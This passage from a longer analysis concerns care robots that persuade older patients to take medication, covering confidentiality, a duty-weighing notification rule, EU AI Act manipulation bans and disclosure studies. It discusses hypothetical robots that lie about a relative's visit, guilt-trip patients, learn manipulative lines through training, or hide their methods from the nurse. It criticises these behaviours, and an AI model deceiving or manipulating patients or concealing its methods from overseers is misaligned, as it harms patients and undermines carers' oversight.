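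Loyalty to the patient can also mean hiding things from others. Danaher expects a loyal robot to deceive outsiders sometimes, and compares it to a father who covers up his son's vandalism. If the nurse is an outsider, promising the woman to hide her missed doses from the nurse looks like loyalty. But Danaher adds that a robot may have several users and should betray none of them. A nurse who relies on the robot's reports every week is arguably one of those users, even if she has no friendly relationship with it.

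### The promise not to tell the nurse

In option (e), the robot's promise is also a means of persuasion. The woman may be more willing to listen to its reminders if she doesn't think it is reporting on her. The robot might even offer to keep quiet about Tuesday's tablet if she takes tonight's.

Confidentiality partly justifies the promise. The woman is competent, and until now she has decided for herself what to tell the nurse. Blake points out that doctors and families have largely been unable to see whether patients follow medical advice. Draper and Sorell suggest that when a healthy older person misses a tablet, a sensor could alert that person instead of a remote carer. The person would then be free to take the tablet or not. They argue that competent older people have the same right as younger ones to make their own mistakes and live with the consequences.

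A patient may also have good reason to fear what a robot reports. Blake warns that doctors could use a robot's information to refuse to treat patients who don't follow advice, or to drop them. Surgeons already turn down some patients they expect to recover badly, and transplant panels may refuse an organ to someone they don't trust to take the necessary drugs. Missing blood pressure tablets is unlikely to lead to a refusal of care, but an older woman might reasonably worry that her daughter will see a list of missed doses as proof that she can't live alone.

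The main argument against the promise is that keeping it could endanger the woman. Suppose the nurse sees that her blood pressure is still high, assumes she has been taking her tablets, and concludes that they are too weak. The doctor then prescribes stronger tablets, and the following week the robot persuades the woman to take one. If the old tablets made her dizzy, the new one could make her fall.

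This fall happened because the nurse thought the woman had taken her tablets, not because the woman had missed them. To avoid that mistake, the nurse needs to know that the robot's reports leave out missed doses, though she doesn't necessarily need to know about each one.

The patient's trust also matters on both sides of the question. If the robot reports her without warning, she may stop telling it anything. She might drop the tablet down the sink and let the robot record that she took it, which would leave the nurse with a worse record than before. But if the robot promises to keep quiet and then tells the nurse, it commits what Danaher calls betrayal.

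The robot may not be able to keep its promise to withhold information from the nurse. If the tablet box sends its data to a screen in her office, the promise is a lie to the patient. If the robot does withhold the information and the nurse believes its reports are complete, it deceives her. Either way, someone has a false belief about something that matters to the treatment. The robot can avoid this only if the nurse knows about the arrangement.

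The promise would be even more dangerous if it covered whatever the woman told the robot. Blake asks what should have happened if the resident with the bruises had told Zora that her husband or a care worker had pushed her. Blake also gives the example of a child who tells a robot that she no longer wants to live. Health professionals often have a duty to act when they learn of such dangers. A robot that had promised to keep quiet would have to break that promise or leave the person at risk.

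So the robot should not make the promise as it stands. It could make a narrower one, that it won't report a single missed tablet but will tell the nurse if the woman falls or seems to be in danger, provided the nurse also knows about this promise.

Even a sensible rule about reporting fails if nobody reads the reports. A nurse who hears a patient say that someone pushed her can act at once, but a robot's recording may sit unheard for weeks while the patient thinks she has told somebody. Blake asks how often clinicians would have to check for such disclosures and leaves the question open.

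The case for telling caregivers becomes stronger as dementia progresses. Kubota and colleagues expect some robots to move from giving a person mental exercises to observing her and sharing information with her caregiver. They also warn that automatic alerts may be unreliable. One facial analysis system was fairly accurate with older adults without dementia, but significantly less accurate with those who had it. An alert system could miss a person's distress until someone was hurt, or give so many false alarms that caregivers stopped responding. Kubota and colleagues recommend asking people with dementia for consent repeatedly and treating signs of distress as a possible withdrawal of consent.

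### The patient's secrets and the robot's methods

Suppose the woman does take her tablet on Wednesday because the robot has told her that her daughter is coming to check. The nurse's summary accurately lists the dose as taken at ten past eight, but it leaves out how the robot persuaded her.

Confidentiality is meant to protect the patient, so it doesn't justify this omission, even if a company argues that the conversation was private because it took place in the woman's home. She can decide who knows whether she skipped a tablet, because that is information about her. But the lie about her daughter shows how the robot behaves, and keeping it from the nurse protects only the robot's maker or whoever chose its settings.

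Secrecy about methods is also more harmful than an ordinary gap in the record, because it prevents people from objecting. The woman can't object to the lie while she believes it. Her daughter might object strongly to a robot using her name, and the nurse might think a blood pressure tablet doesn't justify lying, but neither of them knows about the lie. The robot could repeat it the next evening, and the only visible result would be a better record of tablets taken.

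If the robot gets a patient to take a tablet by claiming to be upset, a nurse who sees only the list of doses will think the reminders are working well. She may then recommend the robot to other patients. She also needs to know what the robot said to judge whether it is treating people decently.

Sometimes it is hard to reveal the robot's method without also revealing the patient's secret. The woman might have told the robot that her husband died of a stroke after neglecting his own tablets, and the robot might bring this up every time she refuses. A full transcript would reveal something she had told nobody else. But the nurse would only need to know that the robot has been using the woman's bereavement to pressure her. The nurse could then ask her how she feels about it.

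Option (e) would hide from the nurse both the woman's missed doses and the robot's practice of offering patients secrecy in return for cooperation. The missed doses are the woman's business, and she may have good reasons for keeping them private. But the nurse should know about the robot's practice, even if she never learns which tablets the woman missed.

### What older people say about robots that tell others

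Older people seem to care a good deal about who controls this kind of information. According to Draper and Sorell, people with monitoring equipment at home said in surveys that they disliked losing control over whether to reveal that they were becoming frailer. Research for the same European project as Draper and Sorell's report found that potential users of a care robot also wanted to stay in control. Some users of home monitoring were conscious of being watched and disliked it.

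A patient can object to losing control over what her family is told without wanting to keep it secret. She might be willing to tell her daughter about a fall when they have lunch on Sunday, but hate the idea of a machine sending a message on Tuesday. She would lose the chance to explain what happened, and perhaps to say that she had only tripped over the cat.

Other research that Blake cites found mixed opinions. Most older people in one study thought the user's preferences and autonomy should come first, but they also agreed that cooperating with a robot might be a fair condition of having one at home. Some thought it would be helpful for a robot to encourage healthy behaviour, while others pointed out that patients may have good reasons to refuse, such as painful physiotherapy, or that people don't usually coax other adults in this way. Blake also quotes law professor Fazal Khan on older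 people's fear that robots could stop them from taking ordinary adult risks, such as having a glass of wine or a cigar.

These views come partly from discussions of machines that people had not lived with, so they don't show how anyone would react to a robot that told the nurse something after keeping quiet about it for months. But they are a reason not to treat a patient's agreement to have a robot as agreement to everything it might report.

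### A reminder that decides when to notify the doctor

A robot that reports only some refusals needs a rule for deciding which ones to report. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, developed one of the first such rules. Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* describes how it worked on Nao, the small humanoid robot also used in the study of lonely students. Nao could find a patient, bring a medicine, remind the patient to take it and email an overseer, typically a doctor.

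The robot has to balance three duties. It should help the patient benefit from the medicine, prevent the harm of missing it, and respect the patient's autonomy. It can violate autonomy by giving too many reminders or by notifying the overseer too soon. The method has five steps:

1. The Andersons gave a learning program examples of cases in which people had already judged what was right. For each possible action, numbers showed how far it satisfied or violated each duty.
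2. The program looked for a general rule that fitted the examples. It found that a robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever not doing so would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare.
3. For each medicine, the doctor enters the time it is due, the greatest harm that could come from missing it, how long that harm would take to occur, the greatest benefit of taking it, and how long it would take for that benefit to be lost.
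4. The robot uses these figures to calculate how the balance between its duties changes as time passes.
5. It gives a reminder once the rule favours reminding over not reminding. If the patient still doesn't take the medicine, it notifies the doctor only when the patient could be harmed or could lose considerable benefit.

In an invented example, suppose the doctor rates harm and benefit from 0 to 2, and the harm and the loss of benefit grow steadily from the moment the medicine is due. Notifying the doctor reduces autonomy by 1 point. This is justified only if the harm reaches 1 point or the lost benefit reaches 2, because the rule requires the loss of benefit to be severe. The rule the program learned is more complex but follows the same idea.

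Four medicines are due at 8 pm, and the patient refuses them all despite reminders.

| Medicine | Greatest harm | Greatest benefit | When the robot notifies the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-seizure drug | 2, after 8 hours | 2, lost after 8 hours | Midnight |
| Painkiller | 0 | 2, lost after 6 hours | 2 am |
| Blood pressure tablet | 1, after 48 hours | 1, lost after 24 hours | 8 pm two days later |
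| Vitamin pill | 0 | 1, lost after 24 hours | Never |

For the anti-seizure drug, the harm grows by 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25 points an hour. At 10 pm it is 0.5, less than the harm to the patient's autonomy, so the robot waits. At midnight it reaches 1, and the robot sends the email.

The results for the anti-seizure drug and the vitamin pill seem sensible. The painkiller result is more awkward, because the robot emails a doctor at two in the morning when a competent adult has decided not to take it, perhaps because she isn't in pain. The robot can't work out from the doctor's five figures why she refused.

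The figures for the blood pressure tablet describe what happens after one missed dose, but the woman's risk of a stroke comes mainly from repeatedly skipping tablets. If a doctor accurately entered that missing one tablet does no harm, the robot would never notify anyone, even after she had missed a hundred.

The rule also gives little weight to whether the patient understands what she is refusing. *Robot Be Good* assumes a competent adult patient, yet the rule lets the robot challenge her decision whenever doing so could prevent harm. An earlier version of the Andersons' rule applied only when the patient's decision was not fully autonomous. Without that condition, a competent patient's refusal can only delay the email.

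The Andersons later developed a more general version with the roboticist Vincent Berenz. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) gives an example with seven duties and six actions. Three of the duties (preventing harm, avoiding a lack of interaction and preventing immobility) score zero for every action in this situation. The other scores are as follows.

| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready for work | Do good to the patient | Respect autonomy |
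|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage with the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The robot chooses to remind the patient. Recharging, reminding and looking for a task all score −1 in total, so it couldn't have chosen by adding up the scores. It needs a principle for deciding which duty matters more in the circumstances. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) describe finding such principles from cases in which ethicists agree on the right action, and using them in a simulated and a real robot for elderly care.

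In this table, notifying someone violates the patient's autonomy twice as much as warning her does, and a reminder doesn't violate it at all. That supports warning the woman before contacting the nurse, so that she can explain herself or call the nurse herself. But "If you don't take it, I'll have to tell the nurse" is honest notice only if the robot would report the missed dose anyway because of the danger, and it is a threat if the robot mentions the nurse only because the woman dislikes being reported.

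The seven duties do not include honesty or confidentiality, so the robot would give the same score to an email it sends openly and one it sends without telling the patient. A promise to keep a missed dose secret might count under the duty to honour commitments, but the robot would then treat it the same as a promise to give a reminder at eight.

The doctor's figures also matter to the patient, who may never see them. If the doctor enters 2 instead of 1 as the greatest harm from missing the blood pressure tablet, the robot in the invented example sends its email after 24 hours instead of 48. Unless someone explains this to the woman, she may take the robot's silence on the first evening to mean it has accepted her decision.

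## What laws and standards forbid

A robot can count as manipulative under every philosophical test and still be legal. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that applies in all member states, bans some manipulation by machines, but only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban may therefore not cover a robot that manipulates a patient into better health. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

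### The European bans, element by element

Two of the bans in Article 5 of the Act matter for care robots. Article 5(1)(a), the manipulation ban, protects everyone. Article 5(1)(b), the vulnerability ban, protects people who are easier to exploit because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets both. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A ban applies only if all its elements are present.

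The manipulation ban covers subliminal techniques, which people don't consciously perceive, and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. Under the Commission's guidelines, a system that learns manipulation from its training can count as "purposefully" manipulative even if no human intended it. The guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues on this point. So the ten thousand robots that learned by trial and error to say "I'll be very upset" could meet this part of the ban. The Commission would not count incidental manipulation, provided the company has taken suitable precautions against serious harm.

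The Act's preamble, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 29* page, covers techniques that people notice but can't control or resist, as well as hidden ones. A guilt trip can therefore be covered, even though it passes the hidden influence test because people notice it.

The technique must have the aim or effect of appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. According to the Commission, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the system may be affecting one's behaviour. Authorities would normally consider the average person in the affected group, but they can consider a particular person if the manipulation is personalised, as it would be if a robot had learned what makes one woman feel guilty.

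Only the vulnerability ban requires that a vulnerability be exploited. It also requires distorted behaviour, but not an impaired ability to make an informed decision. One of the Commission's examples is a robot for older people that forces them into activities against their free choice and seriously damages their mental health.

The Commission does not count loneliness as a specific social or economic situation, because anyone can be lonely, though it says the ban on manipulation may cover exploiting loneliness. This makes the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities harder to apply to robots sold largely to lonely people. A regulator could argue that an 82-year-old is lonely because of her age, having outlived her friends, but would then have to show that the robot exploited her loneliness.

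Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The European Commission would consider how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed and how vulnerable the person is. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally aren't significant, but small harms can add up. The company doesn't have to intend the harm, though it matters whether the company could have foreseen it.

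### Three lines about one tablet

The table shows how these elements apply to three of the robot's lines about the evening tablet, assuming that the tablet suits the woman and that the line about other people her age is true.

| Element | (b) Most people your age take theirs | (c) I'll be very upset if you don't | (d) Your daughter is coming to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
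| Distorted decision | Unlikely | Possible, especially if she hears it every night | Likely, if the lie is why she takes the tablet |
| Exploited vulnerability (vulnerability ban only) | Unlikely | Only if it exploits a weakness due to her age or a disability | Only if it exploits a weakness due to her age or a disability |
| Significant harm | Unlikely | Unlikely, unless the guilt builds up | Unlikely |

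A company could dispute the second element for (d) because, despite the lie, the woman still knows what the tablet does and what happens if she skips it. But the Commission's idea of an informed decision also includes other information that matters to the choice, and the visit was the reason she changed her mind.

The company has a much easier defence under the last element. The guidelines describe a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. Quitting causes them discomfort and stress, but the Commission says the ban does not cover the chatbot because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. A second chatbot is also meant to promote a healthy lifestyle, but it exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes them to exercise without rest or water. If this could be expected to give someone a heart attack, the ban applies even if the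 provider meant well.

The first element concerns the method, but a method that meets it can still be allowed if the last element is not met. If the woman takes her tablet every night for a year to spare the robot's feelings, and her blood pressure comes down, the robot has probably not broken either ban.

That changes if the tablet makes her dizzy. Suppose the robot never asks why she is refusing it, but tells her every evening how upset it will be if she doesn't take it. She takes the tablet, falls on the way to the bathroom and breaks her hip. A broken hip is significant harm, and the company could hardly call the fall unforeseeable when its robot never asked about her refusal and dizziness is a well-known side effect of blood pressure medicine. Months of dread about disappointing the robot might also count as psychological harm, though that would be harder to prove.

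EU consumer law does not require significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices that could lead consumers into transactional decisions they would not otherwise make. The ban would fit a robot that used guilt to get its owner to renew her subscription. It fits less well if the robot uses guilt to get her to take a tablet she already has, because she isn't buying anything.

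Courts have probably not settled these questions yet. The bans have applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written about a year after the bans took effect, found no announced enforcement actions. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The recitals on Article 5 in its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explain new bans on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material, but they do not mention any change to the rules on manipulation.

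### Medical treatment and consent

Recital 29 also protects lawful practices in medical treatment, such as psychological treatment or physical rehabilitation, if they follow the applicable law and medical standards. It gives explicit consent from the patient or a legal representative as an example of such a standard. The 2025 guidelines go further and describe explicit consent as a condition for using subliminal techniques in treatment. A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot create an exemption by itself.

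A physiotherapist who used a persuasive robot in a rehabilitation programme, with the patient's written agreement, would have a good claim to this protection. The claim is weaker for a robot that a daughter bought online for her mother. The mother's pill is medical treatment, but it is less clear that everything the robot says about the pill counts as treatment too. Her agreement to take the pill is also not explicit consent to being lied to about her daughter.

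The mention of legal representatives could matter a great deal in dementia care. If the woman lost capacity and her daughter had legal authority to decide for her, the daughter might be able to consent to the robot's methods. They would still have to meet medical standards, and official advice on lying to people with dementia varies by country.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Article 50 of the Act requires companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the only grace period, which ran until 2 December 2026, was for putting machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. It covered systems already on the market before August.

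In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) lists humanoid robots, AI companions and robotic companion pets among the systems covered. The exception for obvious cases applies only if an average person in the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they were interacting with an AI. Visible mechanical parts make the exception more likely to apply, but a robot pet that looks and behaves much like the real animal does not qualify.

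One clear notice before the first interaction is usually sufficient, but the Commission thinks repeated reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings. Its examples include older people, health advice and companions to which people may become attached, and all three could apply to a care robot. The robot must also identify itself as AI if someone asks what it is or seems confused about it. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough. These guidelines may not be in force yet. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) approved their content on 20 July but postponed formal adoption until all the translations were ready.

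In a dementia ward, this duty would conflict with what many care workers do. Under the guidelines, an AI-powered cat should be designed to disclose what it is whenever a resident seems confused, even though some staff find such reminders cruel. A simpler toy that purrs when stroked may not be an AI system, so Article 50 may not apply to it. The duty also doesn't stop a caregiver from telling a resident that the cat is waiting.

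A company can also easily meet the duty while manipulating someone. If the robot says, "I am an AI system, and I'll be very upset if you don't take your tablet", the woman learns that she is talking to a machine, but not that the machine can't be upset or that the company kept the line because it works. The Commission stresses that complying with Article 50 does not make a practice lawful under the rest of the Act.

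Two other duties relate more closely to the robot's methods. If a care home uses a system that recognises residents' emotions, it must tell them that the system is operating, but it does not have to say what the system is for. The guidelines also expect AI agents, which carry out tasks for people, to disclose on whose behalf they are acting. A care robot that books appointments or emails a doctor might count as an agent. It would then have to answer part of Danaher's Cyrano question about whose motives its signals serve. However, naming the daughter as the person it acts for would not reveal an insurer's targets.

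### American laws on companion AI

New York and California passed two of the first American laws on companion AI. Legislators wrote them mainly with chatbots in mind, but neither law requires the companion to be an app or a website.

New York's law has been in force since November 2025. It covers AI that simulates a sustained human or humanlike relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. ElliQ closely fits this description. At the start of an interaction, the operator must tell users that they are not communicating with a human. This opening notice is required no more than once a day, but the operator must repeat it at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The operator must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

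California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers systems that give humanlike responses, can meet a person's social needs and can sustain a relationship over time. It exempts voice assistants in stand-alone speakers, but only if they neither sustain a relationship nor produce responses likely to stir emotions. The exemption probably covers an ordinary smart speaker but not a robot that says it missed its owner. For adults, the operator has to disclose that the companion is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human, which is unlikely with a robot shaped like a lamp.

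Both laws therefore seem able to cover a talking care robot, but neither bans guilt-tripping an adult into taking medicine. Once the robot has given any notice required, it could treat the woman the same way as before.

### Whether persuasion counts as a safety risk

EU medical device rules may not cover a care robot, even if it can affect a patient's health by arguing with them about taking their tablets. Whether a product counts as a medical device depends largely on the purpose its manufacturer gives it. A robot sold to treat or monitor a disease may qualify, but one sold as company with a reminder function may not.

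The rules for medical devices require manufacturers to reduce risks, which the EU regulation defines by the probability and severity of harm, but they don't single out persuasive methods as a hazard. The risk assessment should therefore cover a guilt trip that could lead a patient to take a medicine that makes her fall, but probably not one that only offends her dignity. The regulation also forbids misleading claims about what a device does, such as advertising medication reminders that a robot can't give.

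The American approach is lighter still. Under its policy on device software, the US Food and Drug Administration generally doesn't enforce its device requirements for low-risk functions, including some reminders and motivational coaching. Because the policy is based on the software's purpose and risk, a robot that encourages someone with facts and one that uses guilt could be regulated the same way.

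Similarly, the AI Act, as amended by the 2026 regulation, counts AI as a safety component only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Functions intended solely to assist the user do not qualify. A system that stops a robot's arm from hitting someone clearly has a safety function. A robot's remark to a patient about her stroke risk is harder to classify, because it aims to protect her health but works by talking to her.

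### Principles and standards without the force of law

In 2011 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, published five principles of robotics, which are not law. The fourth is the most direct rule about deceptive robots. Under it, robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users" and their machine nature should be transparent. Unlike the AI Act, the principle has no threshold of harm. But it is aimed at deception that exploits people, and a company would deny that it exploits a woman by lowering her blood pressure. She might reply that the company used her affection to override her decision, which can reasonably be called exploitation even if she benefits.

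The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who co-wrote *Robotic Nudges*, complained in Technology and Society's *Ethics of Robotic Deception* (2018) that there were "absolutely no guidelines" for researchers on robot deception. The British principle already existed, but Arkin was right that there was little detailed guidance. He added that the question was being considered by an initiative of the IEEE, an international engineering association that writes technical standards.

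In 2017 the IEEE began work on P7008, a standard for "ethically driven nudging" by robots and other autonomous systems, but it had not published a finished version by 2025. The project defines nudges as open or hidden suggestions or manipulations meant to influence a user's behaviour or emotions, which is much broader than the usual definition. All three lines in the table, including the lie, would be nudges under the IEEE's definition, so calling something a nudge would not show whether it was acceptable.

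BS 8611 is the British Standards Institution's guide to the ethical design and use of robots, first published in 2016 and now in a 2023 edition. It asks designers to look for *ethical hazards*, meaning possible sources of harm to psychological, social or environmental wellbeing. The first edition listed deception, whether intentional or not, as one of these hazards, along with loss of trust and addiction to robots. A designer following the guide would have to consider a robot's claim to be upset as a possible hazard, even if the patient's blood pressure improved.

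BS 8611 is a set of recommendations, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law. But a buyer can make it binding on a supplier by writing it into their contract. For example, a local council ordering robots for its care homes could require an assessment under BS 8611 and add its own clause forbidding the robots from telling residents about made-up visits from relatives.

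## Designs that keep the robot's influence visible

A council's contract can forbid a robot to invent visits from relatives, but the woman with the evening tablet will probably never read it, so she has to judge the robot's influence from what it shows her. The robot could show her that it is a machine, what it can sense, what goal it is pursuing and for whom, which technique it is using on her, and whom it informs. Designers can build a feature to disclose each of these, but each feature can fail differently.

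### A franker exercise coach

The simplest thing to disclose is that the robot is a machine. Designers can have it say so and cut any line where it claims to have feelings. Winkle and colleagues tried this in their 2021 paper, after first revisiting what people had thought of the robot in the Bristol wrist experiment.

After the exercise, the researchers explained to all 92 participants why some people consider a robot's social behaviour deceptive. They then asked whether this robot had been deceptive and, if so, whether that was acceptable. Of the 52 people who had met the goodwill or similarity robot, only 3 found its behaviour unacceptable. Of the 24 who had met the neutral robot, which had only given facts, 9 still considered it deceptive but acceptable.

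People often explained that Pepper was obviously a robot just following its program. Its words still had some effect. One participant knew that Pepper "didn't really care", yet said its words "did kind of feel genuine".

The few who objected said the robot's friendliness didn't match its poor monitoring of their exercise. One had done the exercise wrong, heard no correction and felt the robot "didn't seem to have my best interests at heart". A robot that says it has no feelings could still annoy this person by implying it was watching closely.

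For the second study, the researchers rewrote the robot's lines. They showed 121 people online three videos of Pepper guiding an actor, who played a woman with arthritis, through her exercises. The robot did the same job each time, but its conversation differed:

- The *neutral* robot made no social conversation.
- The *emotional* robot was happy to get to know the patient, empathised with her and was pleased with her performance.
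- The *franker* robot mentioned that people had built and programmed it. It talked about other people who had similar difficulties instead of claiming to empathise, and suggested that her therapist would be impressed instead of saying that it was pleased.

The videos showed only the back of the actor's head, and her recorded replies were the same in all three, so viewers learned little from her reactions. The table gives the viewers' average ratings out of 5.

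| Rating | Neutral | Franker | Emotional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeability | 3.31 | 3.87 | 4.02 |
| Goodwill | 3.06 | 3.72 | 3.90 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.52 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Expertise | 3.66 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| Responsibility it should have for monitoring the patient | 2.34 | 2.71 | 2.94 |

The franker robot kept about four fifths of the emotional robot's likeability advantage over the neutral robot. The emotional robot scored significantly higher than the franker one on likeability, goodwill and responsibility for monitoring. The responsibility result counts in the franker robot's favour, because the emotional robot was no better at monitoring.

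When people had to choose, 67 of 120 found the emotional robot most motivating, while 41 chose the franker one. Sixty of 121 would have preferred to work with the emotional robot. Those who chose it liked its caring manner, and those who chose the franker one called it more honest and genuine. Some people found one of the two sociable robots most motivating but would have preferred to work with the neutral one. Winkle and colleagues concluded that designers should let users adjust how humanlike a robot is, instead of avoiding humanlike behaviour wherever possible.

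We can't tell from these ratings which robot a patient should have. The researchers used likeability and credibility as stand-ins for persuasiveness because likeable and credible people tend to be more persuasive. But in their wrist experiment, participants who liked the robot more did not do more repetitions. The franker robot might motivate patients just as well as the emotional one, or much less.

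The great majority of the online viewers said that none of the three robots was deceptive, whereas many people who had met Pepper thought it was. Winkle and colleagues suspect that the risk is easier to dismiss when watching a robot than when meeting one, so they recommend face-to-face tests.

Neither study included vulnerable adults. One Bristol participant found the friendly talk a waste of time but thought it might help "people who are on their own all day". Such people might well enjoy it more, but they might also find it harder to refuse a robot that had been friendly to them.

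The franker robot says that the therapist would be impressed, which attributes the feeling to someone who can have it, but the therapist may never hear about the session. A care robot should not say that a therapist or nurse will be pleased unless that person has said so.

### Saying what the robot is trying to do

The woman already knows that her robot is a machine, but she may not know that it is trying to change her mind, or how. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared these two kinds of disclosure in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, using an experiment with 1,500 British adults.

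Each participant rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated it again. The chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade. Support rose by 12.6 points in the group that saw no notice, and by 13.1 points in the group that saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal, and their support rose by only 6.3 points.

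The label probably made no difference because 98–99% of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI. This suggests that the kind of notice Article 50 of the AI Act requires does little to protect people who already know they are talking to a machine. The people who saw the instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they weren't significantly angrier.

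The result doesn't show that honesty would halve a care robot's effect. The third group learned that someone had told the chatbot to conceal its purpose, which would make most people suspicious. An honest care robot would have no such instruction to disclose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't say how much of the drop came from learning about the concealment and how much from learning about the goal or the method. They also warn that such notices may have less effect as people get used to them, which is likely to matter for a robot that repeats one every evening.

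Research on nudges is more encouraging for designers who worry that openness will make a robot useless. *Defaults at Work*, which is about getting office staff to work standing up, cites several studies in which disclosing a nudge, or even its goal, did not significantly weaken it. In *Cueing healthier alternatives for take-away*, a notice told customers that a nudge was meant to help them choose healthy food, and they bought about as much fresh fruit as they had without the notice. However, the notice didn't mention that the products had been rearranged. *Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) even found that volunteering information about a nudge made people more likely to go along with online default settings.

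One possible reason for the difference is that many customers already want to eat more fruit, whereas the chatbot was meant to change people's political opinions. If so, disclosure would reduce a robot's influence only slightly when the patient shares its goal, and more when she doesn't, but these studies didn't test that. Moving fruit to another shelf is also very different from arguing with someone, which could help explain the difference.

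Making the robot's influence visible will probably prevent some useful persuasion. If the woman takes her tablet only as long as she doesn't notice what the robot is doing, she will miss more tablets with an open robot, and a missed tablet can matter. But a company should first find out how many of those missed tablets it could prevent by other means, such as changing the reminder time or getting her dizziness treated.

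A practical design would have the robot answer whenever the patient asks, "Why did you say that?" It might reply, "You asked me to help you remember this tablet, which your doctor prescribed. I mentioned strokes because you told me that was your reason for taking it." This answer covers the goal, the people behind it and the technique. If an insurer pays the company for better adherence, the answer should include that too.

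The answer may be false, however, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with why the system picked the line. The company should therefore base the explanation on stored settings and on what it rewarded during training. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures of purpose to be binding and open to audit, because whoever deploys a system could otherwise misdescribe it.

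Even a true explanation may reassure people more than it prompts them to check what a robot tells them, for example by ringing a pharmacist. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) asked people what they would do if a home robot contradicted their memory of when to take a medicine. Most said they would follow the robot, however much it explained about where its information came from.

### What it senses and what it passes on

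The manufacturer could show a patient when the robot is sensing by fitting a sliding cover over the camera and a light that shares the microphone's power supply, so that software can't turn off the light and keep recording. But if the light is on all day, she will soon stop noticing it.

A patient may also misread what the robot shows her. *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations* describes an animal-shaped companion that may keep recording after people put it to sleep because they have had enough of it. People would assume that a sleeping robot isn't recording, so putting it to sleep should turn off its microphones. The robot then can't detect the sound of a fall, and the patient should know this when she decides how to use it.

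Another design keeps the patient's conversations inside the home. Respess, Blalock and Lobaton, in *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, describe a pilot in which 11 older adults and 9 family care partners met a Pepper robot called Sava. They argue that such a robot's language model should run locally and offline, with several layers of encryption. This would help keep out hackers and advertisers, but it wouldn't show the patient what the robot remembers or what it will tell the visiting nurse.

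If a hidden person may operate the robot, staff can tell patients just before the session. In one of the dementia studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, staff showed participants a picture of a remote-controlled robot, explained that somebody would talk through it, and repeated this immediately before the session. The participants included the woman who treated the robot as her student, so the explanation may not have stayed with her, although a person was in fact listening.

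A robot can ask people for permission before sharing what it has learned about them. In *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching*, Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven showed 200 people four videos of a client, a human coach and an on-screen robot that had analysed the client's activity tracker and calendar. In every video, the robot told the coach that the client had been cycling or jogging and that a "date night" might have involved "intimate activity". The videos differed in whether the robot first told the client what it had worked out and whether it asked permission to share this with the coach. The ratings are averages on a seven-point scale.

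| Told the client what it had worked out | Asked permission | Privacy appropriateness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2.77 | 3.96 |
| Yes | No | 2.94 | 4.10 |
| No | Yes | 4.17 | 4.46 |
| Yes | Yes | 4.75 | 4.81 |

Asking the client made a large difference to how people rated the robot's handling of privacy, but telling the client without asking made almost none. The researchers also varied whether the robot spoke up unprompted and tested only four of the eight possible combinations, so they can't fully separate the effects.

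The client in these videos approved everything, so the coach heard the same private details whether or not the robot had asked. In the third video, the client gave permission without hearing what the robot had inferred, yet people rated it well above the second, in which the client heard everything but was not asked for permission. A company could therefore get good ratings by asking for permission in a way that does not protect clients. The robot should read out exactly what it wants to share before asking for permission.

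It should also choose a suitable moment, because it is hard for a client to ask the robot to keep something from someone who is in the room. Ninety-nine participants wanted the robot to ask only before the session, while the client was alone with it, and 100 wanted it to ask both then and during the session. Only one wanted it to ask just during the session.

People were also unsure whom the robot worked for. The videos never said who owned it, but 97 participants thought it belonged to the coach and 86 to a third party. Only six thought it belonged to the client alone.

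### Records that both sides can read

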